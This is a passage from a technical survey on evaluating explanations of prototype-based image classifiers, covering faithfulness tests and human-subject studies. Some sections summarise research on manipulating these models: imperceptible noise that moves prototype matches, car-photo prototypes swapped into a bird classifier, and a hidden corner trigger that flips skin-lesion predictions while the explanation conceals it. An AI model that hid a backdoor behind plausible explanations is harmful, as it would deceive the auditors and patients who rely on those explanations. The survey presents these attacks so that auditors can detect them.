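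No run removed the same number of images at random. This is the most important missing control, because a curated set is also smaller and has a different mix of classes. If P-17 is more common in 2s than in 7s, removing the images that contain it leaves fewer 2s to train on, which could make the network less likely to output "2" regardless of what the prototype shows.

After two epochs on the curated set, the network mistook an average of 6.4 sevens for twos and 2.6 twos for sevens, with standard deviations of 5.95 and 2.42. If the two errors varied independently, their total would have a standard deviation of about 6.4. The actual figure was 4.9, so runs with more errors of one kind tended to have fewer of the other. This is some reason to worry that fine-tuning moves the boundary between the two digits back and forth without separating them better.

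A fair control would remove the same number of images from each digit as the curated set does, but choose them at random, and would report both kinds of error. If confusions fall just as much, the drop is not due to P-17. The test should also start from many separately trained networks and search for the uncertain prototype again in each. Five repeats from one network show how much fine-tuning varies, but not whether I2X finds harmful prototypes in general.

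### Changing together and causing

The regression cannot separate the effects of prototypes that always change together. Suppose the top stroke and the corner of a 7 both gain 1 in intensity whenever confidence in 7 rises by 0.6. With a small penalty λ, ridge regression gives each a coefficient of about 0.3, even if the network uses only the corner. The strokes of a digit often occur together, so this problem is likely common.

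The direction of the effect is uncertain too. The weights change at every step, and a single change can make the network more confident and make Grad-CAM highlight the corner. The regression would then attribute the gain in confidence to the corner, even though the corner didn't cause it.

Park and colleagues show how to test such a claim. They score a neuron's change between two checkpoints by the share of a class's images for which a small step in the direction of that change would raise the class's logit. In one network, a neuron's change from responding to orange circles to responding to hands scored 0.92 for "bow tie", since most photographs of bow ties show a person wearing one. They then undid changes by giving neurons in the later network their earlier activations. Undoing the highest-scoring quarter of changes reduced accuracy most, while undoing a random quarter reduced it moderately,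 so the scores did predict which changes mattered for accuracy.

The same test would work for I2X. An experimenter could take the network just after P-19 became evidence for 7, restore the earlier features at P-19's patches, and measure how much the margin of 7 over 2 shrinks, then repeat this with an equal number of random patches. If the margin shrinks no more for P-19's patches than for the random ones, the regression shows only a correlation.

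This would establish what a prototype does in the network, but not which training images made the network use it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) defines the effect of an image at a particular training step as the difference in loss on a test example between the finished network and the one that would have resulted without the image at that step. Calculating this exactly requires retraining from that step, so the paper approximates it by following the small change through all later steps. Applied to images with P-17, the method could show whether they caused the confusion and at what stage. Any check by retraining needs averages over many runs, because even a one-bit change can lead to a very different network, so a single run without an image would provide little evidence.

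### How much depends on Grad-CAM

I2X measures intensity only through Grad-CAM, which can highlight parts of an image that the network doesn't use. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) trained a network that could not use the bottom 24% of its images, and Grad-CAM still highlighted objects there.

This objection is weaker for I2X than it looks. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the fault to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over the image. They prove that this averaging does no harm at the last convolutional layer if the network then only averages its feature maps and passes the results to one linear layer. ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 end this way, so I2X's maps should be sound if they come from that layer. In other networks, Draelos and Carin's own method,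 HiResCAM, would be safer than Grad-CAM.

Rescaling is probably the bigger problem. Draelos and Carin describe the standard practice of setting negative values to zero and stretching each map to run from 0 to 1. If I2X follows it, changes in intensity can be misleading. Suppose the stroke and the corner have raw values of 2 and 4, which become 0.5 and 1. If both double, the rescaled values stay the same and I2X records no change. If only the corner changes, falling to 2, the stroke's intensity rises from 0.5 to 1 although its evidence is unchanged. Setting negative values to zero also removes any sign that a patch counts against the class.

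This is simple to fix for these two networks because the map's values before rescaling add up to the class's logit, apart from a constant and a fixed scale. Summing them over a prototype's patches gives the prototype's exact contribution to the logit at that checkpoint, and subtracting the same sum for a rival class gives its contribution to the margin. I2X averages over the patches instead, so a long stroke and a small dot can have the same intensity even when the stroke contributes far more. The exact contributions would show whether P-26 really switched from supporting one class to supporting the other, without the regression.

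Repeating the analysis with a different kind of saliency map would also help. *Concept-Monitor* (2023), which follows what individual neurons respond to during training, similarly uses three different methods to label the neurons. All three showed networks progressing from simple concepts to more complex ones.

None of this would show that I2X works on harder images. Digits are centred on a blank background, so a prototype often corresponds to a stroke in a familiar place. CIFAR-10 has only 45 pairs of classes, far fewer than the collection of 200 bird species has. Bird photographs would be a good next test, since the species share many parts and annotators have marked their locations. Computing time need not rule this out, since Park and colleagues worked with ImageNet and took less than an hour to add a checkpoint to their analysis.

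## Checking that the explanation is true to the model

A prototype network's logits are weighted sums of its prototype activations. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) therefore call the network's reasoning correct by design and say that only the step from latent vectors to pictures needs testing. But most people see only the pictures, which can mislead even when the arithmetic behind them is exact.

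### A match in the latent space that people cannot see

Showing a prototype beside an image patch helps only if the two look alike to a person for roughly the same reason that they are close in the latent space. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) tested this on ProtoPNets trained to recognize 200 bird species and found that a patch and a prototype could look alike but be far apart in the latent space, or look different but be close.

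In their first experiment, they started with a network that correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in a photograph. In 40 small steps, they changed the photograph's pixels to lower the similarity to the prototype at the head and raise it at another place. No pixel changed by more than 8/255 of the brightness range, which is too little for a person to notice. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, but still named the right species. To measure how often this works, they tried to move the matches of the five most activated prototypes in each of 200 photographs, and counted a photograph as a success if at least one match moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

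One success in five tries is a lenient standard, and somebody has to craft the noise, so we can infer little about ordinary photographs from these rates. The second experiment is more worrying because it needs no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues saved all images of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint artefacts, and did not compress the images of the other 100 species. Such a difference could easily arise when a collection comes from several sources. The last column of the table gives the accuracy after a repair in which every training image had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species.

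| Encoder | Test images compressed like the training images | Original test images | Original test images, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The networks relied heavily on the compression artefacts, but their explanations showed only bird parts beside similar bird parts. Since half of the species were compressed, a network can use the artefacts to tell a compressed species from an uncompressed one, but not to tell apart two species from the same half. A row of plausible crow prototypes would look the same for both comparisons.

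The repair lowers accuracy only slightly and makes the activations steadier, though not completely steady. Repairing the first fault lowers accuracy much more. Adversarial training against such noise cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

Simple changes to a photograph can expose the same gap. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) altered a photograph of a western grebe. When they cropped it to the bird's head, two of ProtoPNet's three best-matching prototypes belonged to other species. When they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the top three showed the background of another species' photograph. ProtoTree's path through its tree did not change in either case. This is only one example,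 but anyone can repeat the test with their own photographs.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) had already offered a partial remedy before Hoffmann and colleagues published, in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. For each match, they list how much hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture contributed. They alter one property of the image at a time, such as by shifting the colours or warping the outlines with a wave, and measure how far the similarity falls at the same patch. If a similarity of 4 falls to 1.5 after a change of hue and to 3.8 after a change of shape (invented numbers), hue scores 2.5 and shape 0.2. They set the five alterations to move the latent vectors by the same average distance, so that the scores are comparable.

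To describe a prototype in general, they average these scores over the training images, weighting each image by its similarity to the prototype. One prototype shows red webbed feet. It scored high for hue and low for shape, and its best matches from other species had red feet, though a person would probably assume that the webbing mattered most. Hue mattered little for another prototype that seems to show a red eye, and its matches included black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye.

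The list covers only the properties somebody thought to alter. None of the five would have exposed the JPEG artefacts, but adding compression as a sixth would. Nauta and colleagues also report that the average scores do not differ significantly between training and test images, yet their p-values are tiny, which would normally indicate a significant difference. The scores are worth recalculating on new images before anyone relies on them.

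### The box is in the wrong place

ProtoPNet shows where a prototype matched by stretching its 7 by 7 grid of similarities over the image and drawing a box around the highest values. In a deep network, a single cell of the grid can depend on the whole image, so pixels outside the box may also have contributed to the match.

One test is to change only what lies outside the box, which should leave the activation the same if the box is right. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) took the most activated prototype in each test photograph and searched for the change outside its box that lowered the activation most. They then retrained the networks with two fixes. Masking covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, and an alignment loss penalizes the network if a prototype's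 similarity map changes when everything outside its region is removed. The table shows the best version of each network.

| Network | Fall in activation | Accuracy before and after the change | Fall in activation after repair | Accuracy before and after the change, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8%, 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2%, 77.4% |
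| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5%, 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9%, 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6%, 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6%, 81.5% |

The search looks for the worst case, so ordinary changes to a background should do less harm. In ProtoPNet, though, the change it found made an average of 13.5 more prototypes from other species rank above the one in the box. Pixels that the explanation leaves out can therefore affect the comparison with a rival class as well as the support for the class itself.

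Masking alone reduced ProtoPNet's fall on birds to 5.0% and slightly raised its accuracy. On photographs of cars, masking made almost no difference (28.3% against 28.4%), but adding the alignment loss reduced the fall to 1.3%. That loss lengthens training by about 40%, so Sacha and colleagues' results suggest trying masking first and measuring the fall again.

The opposite test deletes the pixels that the display marks as most important. If the display is right, the similarity should fall sharply. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, deleted up to 2% of each image in small steps. For ProtoTree on bird photographs, the matched patches kept on average 95% of their similarity when the deleted pixels were those marked by the standard display, and 65% when they were those marked by prototypical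 relevance propagation (PRP). PRP applies layer-wise relevance propagation to the similarity score instead of a logit, so it accounts for the encoder's computation.

The choice of display also changed what an auditor would conclude about bias. With the standard display, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matched patches seemed to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the marked pixels lay on the bird. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%. The gap was far smaller for a ProtoPNet with the same type of encoder (8.8% against 8.0% of matched patches), probably because its photographs were cropped to the bird, so even a misplaced box would almost always overlap it. Xu-Darme and colleagues also note that imprecise boxes can hide a real bias.

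A more accurate visualization isn't always clearer. For a red-breasted merganser, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that PRP highlighted the beak, while the prototype's box showed the back of the head. PRP often highlighted the nearest edges, which didn't make the researchers any surer what the prototype represented.

*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) uses a segmentation model to divide the image into regions, crops a rectangle around each one, and passes each crop through the encoder separately. The activation for a match therefore depends only on the pixels inside one crop.

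On birds, ProtoMask's displays covered 42.6% of the object, compared with 10.1% for ProtoPNet. But large crops score well on coverage almost automatically, and many of ProtoMask's prototypes covered most of the bird. Its displays therefore locate the evidence more firmly, but often only to somewhere on the bird. Its prototypes showed the same body part consistently only 6.1% of the time, compared with 47.1% for ProtoPNet. ProtoMask's accuracy was 73.0%, against 68.6% for ProtoPNet under the same training routine, but it fell to 60.1% with a second segmentation model.

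### Car parts that classify birds

A network can keep its accuracy while its prototypes become absurd. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, trained ProtoViT, a prototype network whose encoder is a vision transformer, on the 200 bird species. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar vector from a collection of car photographs and fine-tuned the network for ten epochs. The table gives average accuracies from five runs:

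| Encoder | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

For one least auklet, DeiT-Small's strongest evidence was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4. Blue birds matched blue cars, and one prototype linked black wings to a black car door.

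This can happen because two thousand similarities to fixed points describe where a patch lies in the latent space, whatever the points originally showed, and the last layer can learn new weights for those similarities. An experiment with handwritten digits supports this explanation. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, froze random vectors as prototypes, trained the rest of the network, and got about the same accuracy as with learned prototypes.

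So high accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes mean anything. Looking at the bird patches nearest to each prototype would not help much either, since the patches nearest to the car-door prototype were a coherent set of black wings. A better check is for an auditor who has the training images to recompute the distances between prototypes and training patches. After the projection step, every prototype should be at distance zero from some training patch, but a car prototype would not be at distance zero from any bird patch.

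PIP-Net has no projection step, so this substitution does not work on it. Baniecki and Biecek instead attacked it by placing a small trigger in a corner of the image. They fine-tuned PIP-Nets on extra copies of skin photographs, with the trigger added and the label switched between benign and malignant. A loss term kept the latent vectors of each copy close to those of the original. The best of these networks had an accuracy of 87.5% on clean images, down from 87.6%, and the trigger changed its prediction 91.0% of the time. The explanation could look nearly the same as before and leave the trigger out. One can search for such a fault by covering small squares of the image one at a time and checking whether the prediction changes when a square that the explanation doesn't mark is covered.

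Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottleneck models would be harder to manipulate, because these models predict labelled concepts such as "red wing" before they predict a class. They did not test this, and such models require somebody to label the concepts.

A prototype can mislead even without an attacker. García-Cuesta and colleagues also trained a network to separate the digit 0 from all other digits, and it reached 99.83% accuracy with four prototypes. One prototype is plainly a 0, and its twelve nearest test images are all zeros. Yet when they converted that prototype's weights into shares, 66% went to "others" and 34% to "0".

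They conclude that this prototype drives decisions for the wrong class, but a zero that lies right on the prototype gets almost nothing from it for either class, because the logits are weighted sums of squared distances, as in Li and colleagues' digit network. Shares of 66% and 34% mean that the two weights differ by ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. Each unit of squared distance from the prototype therefore adds 0.66 to the margin of "0" over "others". This means that the less an image resembles this zero, the more the prototype favors "0", and the other three prototypes have to outweigh that effect.

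García-Cuesta and colleagues propose a score for the weights, which is 1 if every prototype supports a single class and 0 if each supports all classes equally. The score would not reliably catch this fault, because a picture of a 0 whose weight went entirely to "others" would still score 1. A more useful check would compare the class each prototype's weights favour with the class of its nearest training images, and list the disagreements.

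### Prototypes that hardly affect the prediction

Some prototypes appear in the explanation but have little effect on the prediction. Chen and colleagues checked ProtoPNet's prototypes by listing the image patches nearest to each one in the whole training and test sets, and found consistent groups, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. This shows that a prototype has a stable meaning, but not that the prediction depends on it.

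Duplicate prototypes are easy to find. Among the 2,000 prototypes of one ProtoPNet, Nauta and colleagues found 63 pairs of identical prototypes within a species and another 93 pairs that were nearly identical. Five of the ten western grebe prototypes that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues examined showed the neck. Duplicates contribute to the logit, but a reader may mistake five pictures of a neck for five separate reasons. It's more honest to show one picture with the duplicates' combined contribution.

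A large contribution can also be nearly constant. If a crow prototype with a weight of 1 has an activation between 3.0 and 3.1 in every photograph, whether or not it shows a crow, it adds about 3 to the crow logit. That may be the largest contribution, but it barely helps to distinguish one photograph from another. Replacing the activation with its average, 3.05, is a fairer test of the prototype's importance than setting it to zero, because it changes the logit by at most 0.05, while setting it to zero would remove about 3 and make the prototype look important. Repeating this test for every prototype, and recording how much the margins change and how many predictions change, shows which prototypes are worth keeping.

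Pruning unused prototypes shortens the explanation, but not every network has many to prune. In Meinert and colleagues' comparison, PIP-Net used 1,029 of its 2,048 prototypes on cropped bird photographs and 575 on uncropped ones. ProtoPNet had non-zero weights for all 2,000 of its prototypes.

### Separate tests for support and margin

Removal tests can check both kinds of explanation, but each kind needs a different measurement. If some evidence supports "crow", removing it should lower the crow logit more than removing a random region of the same size would. If the evidence supports "crow rather than magpie", removing it should lower crow's margin over magpie more than its margins over other classes.

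Here is an example with invented numbers. A network labels a photograph "crow". One explanation of why it isn't a magpie cites the beak, and another cites the black shoulder, where a magpie has white feathers. Covering each region in turn gives these results:

| | Original | Beak covered | Shoulder covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow logit | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Magpie logit | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Raven logit | 9 | 6 | 7 |
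| Sparrow logit | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Margin over magpie | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Margin over raven | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Margin over sparrow | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Covering the beak lowers the crow logit by 4, so the beak easily passes the test for support. It fails the test for contrast with "magpie" because the magpie logit also falls by 4, leaving the margin between them unchanged. The beak does explain why the bird isn't classified as a sparrow. Covering the shoulder lowers the crow logit by only 2, but it lowers the margin over "magpie" by 3, more than it lowers either of the other margins.

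The comparison between rivals isn't enough by itself. The fall in a margin is

fall in margin(c, r) = fall in logit(c) − fall in logit(r)

When we compare two rivals, the first term is the same for both and cancels, so the comparison only shows which rival's logit fell least. Evidence that supports ravens and has nothing to do with crows or magpies could pass this test, so the margin over the named rival must also fall in absolute terms. A white shoulder may distinguish magpies and several other pied birds from crows, so it seems better to compare the fall in margin with the average over other classes than to require that the named rival always show the largest fall.

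Removing the evidence by changing a prototype's activation inside the network tests whether the explanation reports the contributions correctly. Removing it by covering pixels also tests whether the box in the picture marks the right place. If changing the activation lowers the margin by 3 but covering the pixels lowers it by only 0.2, the contribution is real, but the box is probably wrong or the network has found the same part elsewhere in the image.

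That second possibility is common enough to plan for. Nauta and Seifert point out that a car-tyre prototype still has a match when one of four tyres is covered. If the tyres have similarity scores of 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7, covering the best match lowers the activation by only 0.1. They recommend covering every sufficiently similar patch. They also warn that covered images may be unlike anything in the training data, and that the shape of the cover can reveal the class. Repeating the test with grey, blurred and noisy covers shows whether the result depends on the cover. Covering random regions of the same size serves the same purpose as the black patch in the pasted-person test.

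If the explanation cites the absence of a feature, such as white feathers, there is nothing to cover, so the test has to add the feature and check that the margin falls.

### The Co-12 tests

Co-12 is a list of twelve properties of a good explanation, each with a name beginning with "Co". Some concern the user or the presentation. Correctness, contrastivity and consistency are the most relevant to whether an explanation is true to the model.

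Nauta and Seifert consider prototype networks contrastive by design because different predictions come from different activations. This is true of the full calculation, but the beak in the example shows that it is not always true of the few pictures a user sees. Nauta and Seifert propose two further tests.

Target sensitivity measures whether the network finds different prototypes in different places, as it should for a red beak and a long tail. Meinert and colleagues measured something similar on bird images, using the five most activated prototypes in each image. Higher scores mean less overlap, and PIP-Net scored 86.8, ProtoPNet 55.0 and ProtoMask 21.6. A low score is a reason to look for duplicate prototypes. In a between-class explanation, however, overlap can be desirable, since a crow-beak prototype and a magpie-beak prototype should both match at the beak. It therefore makes sense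 to calculate the score only within each class.

Target discriminativeness measures whether a separate classifier can predict the class from the explanation. This classifier can receive either the prototypes' activations, as a table of numbers, or their image patches. ProtoViT's car prototypes would pass the test with activations, because a linear layer already classifies up to 85.7% of the birds correctly from them, but should fail with image patches, because a picture of a headlight contains no information about bird species. To test a contrast between two classes, one can give the separate classifier only the displayed prototypes and only photographs of those two classes.

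### Other training seeds

A trained network normally gives the same prototype explanation each time it is given the same image. But retraining can change the evidence, as with the digit 7 in the I2X experiments, so Nauta and Seifert's consistency test compares networks trained with different seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training.

Explanations can vary far more between training runs than accuracy does. Over four seeds on cropped bird photographs, Meinert and colleagues' ProtoPools had an average accuracy of 67.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Their location score averaged 28.5, with a standard deviation of 25.9, whereas PIP-Net's varied by only 0.2. We therefore can't infer much from a single trained ProtoPool about how ProtoPools in general spread their prototypes over a bird.

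Prototypes can't be usefully compared by number across networks, because prototype 12 in one network has no connection with prototype 12 in another. A workable alternative is to train about five networks, give them the same photographs and the same rival class, and add up the contributions to the margin by body part. Suppose the wing provides about 70% of the margin of crow over magpie in four networks and 10% in the fifth. The fifth network's explanation may still be true of that network, but only removal tests on it can settle this. The results would not, however, support the claim that this type of classifier separates crows from magpies by the wing. A hospital that retrains its classifier should also repeat the removal tests before reusing the old explanations.

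## Testing whether the explanations help people

An explanation can describe the model accurately and still not help the reader. Psychologists have long studied how people learn categories from examples, and their work provides some evidence about what the two kinds of explanation should teach. Seeing many members of one category in a row is much like seeing a within-class explanation, such as a row of crow prototypes, while alternating between categories is closer to a between-class explanation.

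### One category at a time, or several mixed together

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, asked students to learn the styles of 12 landscape painters, most of them little known. Each student saw six paintings by each artist, for three seconds apiece, with the artist's name below. For half of the artists, the six paintings came one after another, while the other artists' paintings were mixed together. The students then saw new paintings and picked the artist from a list of the 12 names or clicked "I don't know".

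On the first 12 test paintings, the 120 students correctly named 61% of the artists they had studied mixed together and 35% of those they had studied one at a time. Another 72 students each studied all the paintings in only one of these ways. Those who studied the artists mixed together scored 59%, and those who studied them one at a time scored 36%.

Kornell and Bjork had expected the opposite, since seeing an artist's paintings together should make the common style easier to notice. To check whether mixing only helped students remember the names, they asked 80 other students just to say whether a new painting was by any artist they had studied. These students recognized 77% of the new paintings by artists whose work had been mixed with others' and 67% of those by artists whose work had been shown together, with similar rates of false alarms. So mixing didn't only help with names. But it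 also spreads each artist's paintings out over time, and this experiment can't separate the effect of that delay from the effect of the contrast between artists.

Carvalho and Goldstone (2014), in *Effects of interleaved and blocked study on delayed test of category learning*, describe what each order emphasizes. Alternating between categories helps people contrast them, while studying them one at a time draws attention to what the members of each have in common. Three later experiments, which Carvalho and Goldstone (2017) report in *The Sequence of Study Changes What Information Is Attended to*, tested this with two measures of a feature:

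- Category validity is the share of a category's members that have the feature.
- Cue validity is the share of all items with the feature that belong to the category.

Category validity, the share of a category's members that have a feature, corresponds roughly to the within-class view. Cue validity, the share of items with the feature that belong to the category, corresponds roughly to the between-class view. Participants studied drawings of alien creatures in two categories of nine. A distinguishing feature, such as a certain kind of antenna, appeared in three members of one category and none of the other, so its category validity was 0.33 and its cue validity was 1. A characteristic feature appeared in six members of each category, so its category validity was 0.67 and its cue validity was 0.5. People who alternated between the categories learned the distinguishing features relatively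 well, while people who studied one category at a time learned the characteristic features relatively well.

That is close to what one would hope for from the two kinds of explanation, but whether it is better to mix categories or study them one at a time depends on the material. *Similarity matters* (2019), a meta-analysis of 59 studies, found that mixing was better by 0.42 standard deviations on average. The advantage was 0.67 for paintings, but for words, studying one category at a time was better by 0.39. Mixing helped more when the categories resembled each other, as bird species do. It also helped more when the members of a category differed from each other. This second result is harder to explain, because Carvalho and Goldstone had found that studying one category at a time helped when its members had little in common.

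These learners were also learning to sort paintings or creatures themselves, whereas someone inspecting a classifier wants to know how the classifier sorts them, including its mistakes. The learners saw dozens of examples, while an explanation usually shows a handful.

In Kornell and Bjork's first experiment, 78% of the students did better when different artists' paintings were mixed, yet 78% said that studying one artist at a time had been at least as good. They said this after taking the test, with feedback on every answer. Seeing similar things in a row feels like learning, and this probably also applies to explanations of classifiers. Researchers who ask people which explanation they prefer may therefore get the wrong answer about which one teaches them more.

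### Typical examples make a better impression

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) provides the most direct comparison of the two kinds of example. In the study, 1,150 players saw explanations in QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognize it. "Normative" explanations showed training drawings of the object the player had meant to draw, and "comparative" explanations showed drawings from similar-looking classes.

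When the network had failed to recognize the drawing, players who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve players' opinions. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limits and may have surprised people.

This result seems to favor the within-class view, but it only concerns people's impressions of the network. The network had just failed, so a higher opinion of it was not necessarily more accurate. A player who learned that the network confuses two kinds of drawing may have thought less of it but understood it better. Testing this would require asking players to predict the network's next guesses.

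Some evidence suggests that similar examples can make a classifier's mistakes look reasonable. In the two experiments in *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021), which had 349 participants in total, people who saw similar past cases beside a classifier's output judged its misclassifications to be more correct. This is useful if the aim is to understand a mistake, such as a misread 7, but it's a problem if the person's job is to catch it.

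### Accepting a label and choosing between labels

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, designed two tasks that show this problem. In the agreement task, participants see one prediction with its explanation and say how confident they are that the prediction is right. In the distinction task, they see explanations for four classes side by side and pick the correct class. Kim and colleagues used bird photographs and left out the species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds.

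Each of the 19 studies had 50 participants. The table gives the results for birds. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image and shows it as a heat map.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class picked from four |
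|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Accepting a wrong prediction because someone trusts the system too much is called over-reliance. In this test, the explanations were the only information people had for judging the predictions.

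A method can score well on the agreement task by causing over-reliance. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 photographs. One method persuades people to accept 95% of all predictions, right or wrong. They make 76 correct decisions about the right predictions and 1 about the wrong ones, for a total of 77. With a second method, people accept 75% of the right predictions and reject half of the wrong ones, so they make 60 + 10 = 70 correct decisions. The first method scores higher, although it doesn't help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

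The gap between the first two columns of the table is a better measure. It is 19.6 percentage points for ProtoPNet, 18.0 for BagNet, 5.2 for Grad-CAM and 3.2 for ProtoTree. By this measure, ProtoPNet's explanations were the most informative, though not very informative. In the distinction task, Grad-CAM did best by a wide margin. A method that does well when people judge one label may do badly when they compare several, or the other way around.

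Grad-CAM's lead also disappears when the network is wrong. People then picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But when Kim and colleagues asked which class the network had predicted, 53.6% of the answers were right. The maps helped people somewhat in identifying the network's prediction, but not in judging whether it was correct. Kim and colleagues did not run this part for the two prototype networks, so we don't know whether prototypes would have done better.

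They also simplified the prototype explanations considerably. Participants saw ProtoPNet's matched regions without most of the technical details, and only the last two decisions of ProtoTree, whose full tree had overwhelmed people in a pilot. The results therefore apply only to a simple display of matches, and a display of contributions to the margin might do better or worse.

### Do people see the same similarity?

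Participants in HIVE also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. As with the compressed photographs in the previous section, the network's similarity scores differed from people's judgments. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the scores and the participants' ratings was only 0.06.

The evidence of a gap for ProtoPNet is weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues base this conclusion on rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). They seem to have expected agreement to produce a negative correlation, and the p-values match those for a sample of only ten data points. With so few, a correlation of −0.52 could easily reflect real agreement.

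*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) raises other objections to HIVE. People may disagree about what each point on a rating scale means. Unlike the networks themselves, HIVE's display sorted prototypes by class and hid their activations. It also used ProtoPNet's imprecise rectangular boxes.

Their own experiments test separately whether the prototype shows anything recognizable, whether it resembles the region it matched, and whether the decision makes sense, which it may not even if both pictures do. They trained six part-prototype networks, along with a method that extracts concepts without labels, on birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives. In the first experiment, people saw prototypes from two methods and chose the better one, which is easier than giving each a score. An outline, rather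 than a box, marked the area where the activation was above 70%. Each batch of ten pairs included two with a known answer, to catch people who weren't paying attention.

This is a sound way to find bad prototypes, but it favours the within-class view. Davoodi and colleagues asked participants to imagine someone saying that the picture shows a bird because of the marked part, and to consider how much they would agree. A clear picture of a wing would pass this test even if every species in the collection had the same wing. Participants only needed to know what a bird is, so the experiment can't show whether prototypes help anyone tell two species apart.

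Similarity ratings also can't show whether people and the model rely on the same property, which was the problem with the red webbed feet. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. Asking people what the model would do with a red square would reveal more than asking how similar the two objects are.

### Showing the classes it nearly chose

If examples from the predicted class make people too trusting, one remedy is to show examples from other likely classes too. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *PCNN* with 60 people who were not bird experts. Each person saw 30 photographs with the classifier's label and had to accept or reject each label. As an explanation, 33 of the people saw the five most similar training photographs from the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one photograph from each of the five most probable species.

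| | Five from the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| All decisions correct | 54.55% | 64.58% |

When people saw photographs of only one species, they accepted nearly four out of five wrong labels. A Caspian tern looks much like an elegant tern, and someone who sees only Caspian terns has no reason to suspect the mistake. Seeing other species made people reject more labels, both right and wrong, but it also made them better at telling the two apart. The gap between the shares of right and wrong labels they accepted grew from 13 to 29 percentage points.

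Whether this is an improvement in practice depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues drew their photographs from 300 right and 300 wrong predictions, but their classifier was 88.59% accurate. If e is the share of wrong predictions, the share of correct decisions is

(1 − e) × (right labels accepted) + e × (wrong labels rejected)

At the classifier's real error rate, e = 0.1141, this gives 83.2% correct decisions for examples from one species and 76.3% for examples from five, assuming that people behave as they did in the experiment. The better explanation leads to more wrong decisions at this error rate because people reject so many correct labels. Accepting every label would be correct 88.6% of the time.

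The examples from several species are the better choice only if more than about 29% of predictions are wrong, or if accepting a wrong label is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The second condition is easy to meet in medicine, where rejecting a label may just mean a colleague takes another look. It probably isn't met when someone uses a phone to name birds.

We can't tell from the experiment why seeing photographs of other species helped people. The photographs may have revealed a difference between two terns, or they may just have reminded people that other terns exist. A list of the five most probable names might have had some of the same effect. The experiment also used whole photographs without marking which parts favoured which species, so a proper between-class explanation could help people more.

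Researchers also haven't settled which rival examples to show. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites earlier research in which examples near the boundary between classes often gave people more insight than the examples most similar to the input. But it also cites a study by Delaney and colleagues in which people asked to explain misclassifications by editing the images often changed them more than necessary, making them more like typical members of the class. Showing a typical magpie instead of a borderline one makes it clearer what a magpie is, but less clear how little would have to change.

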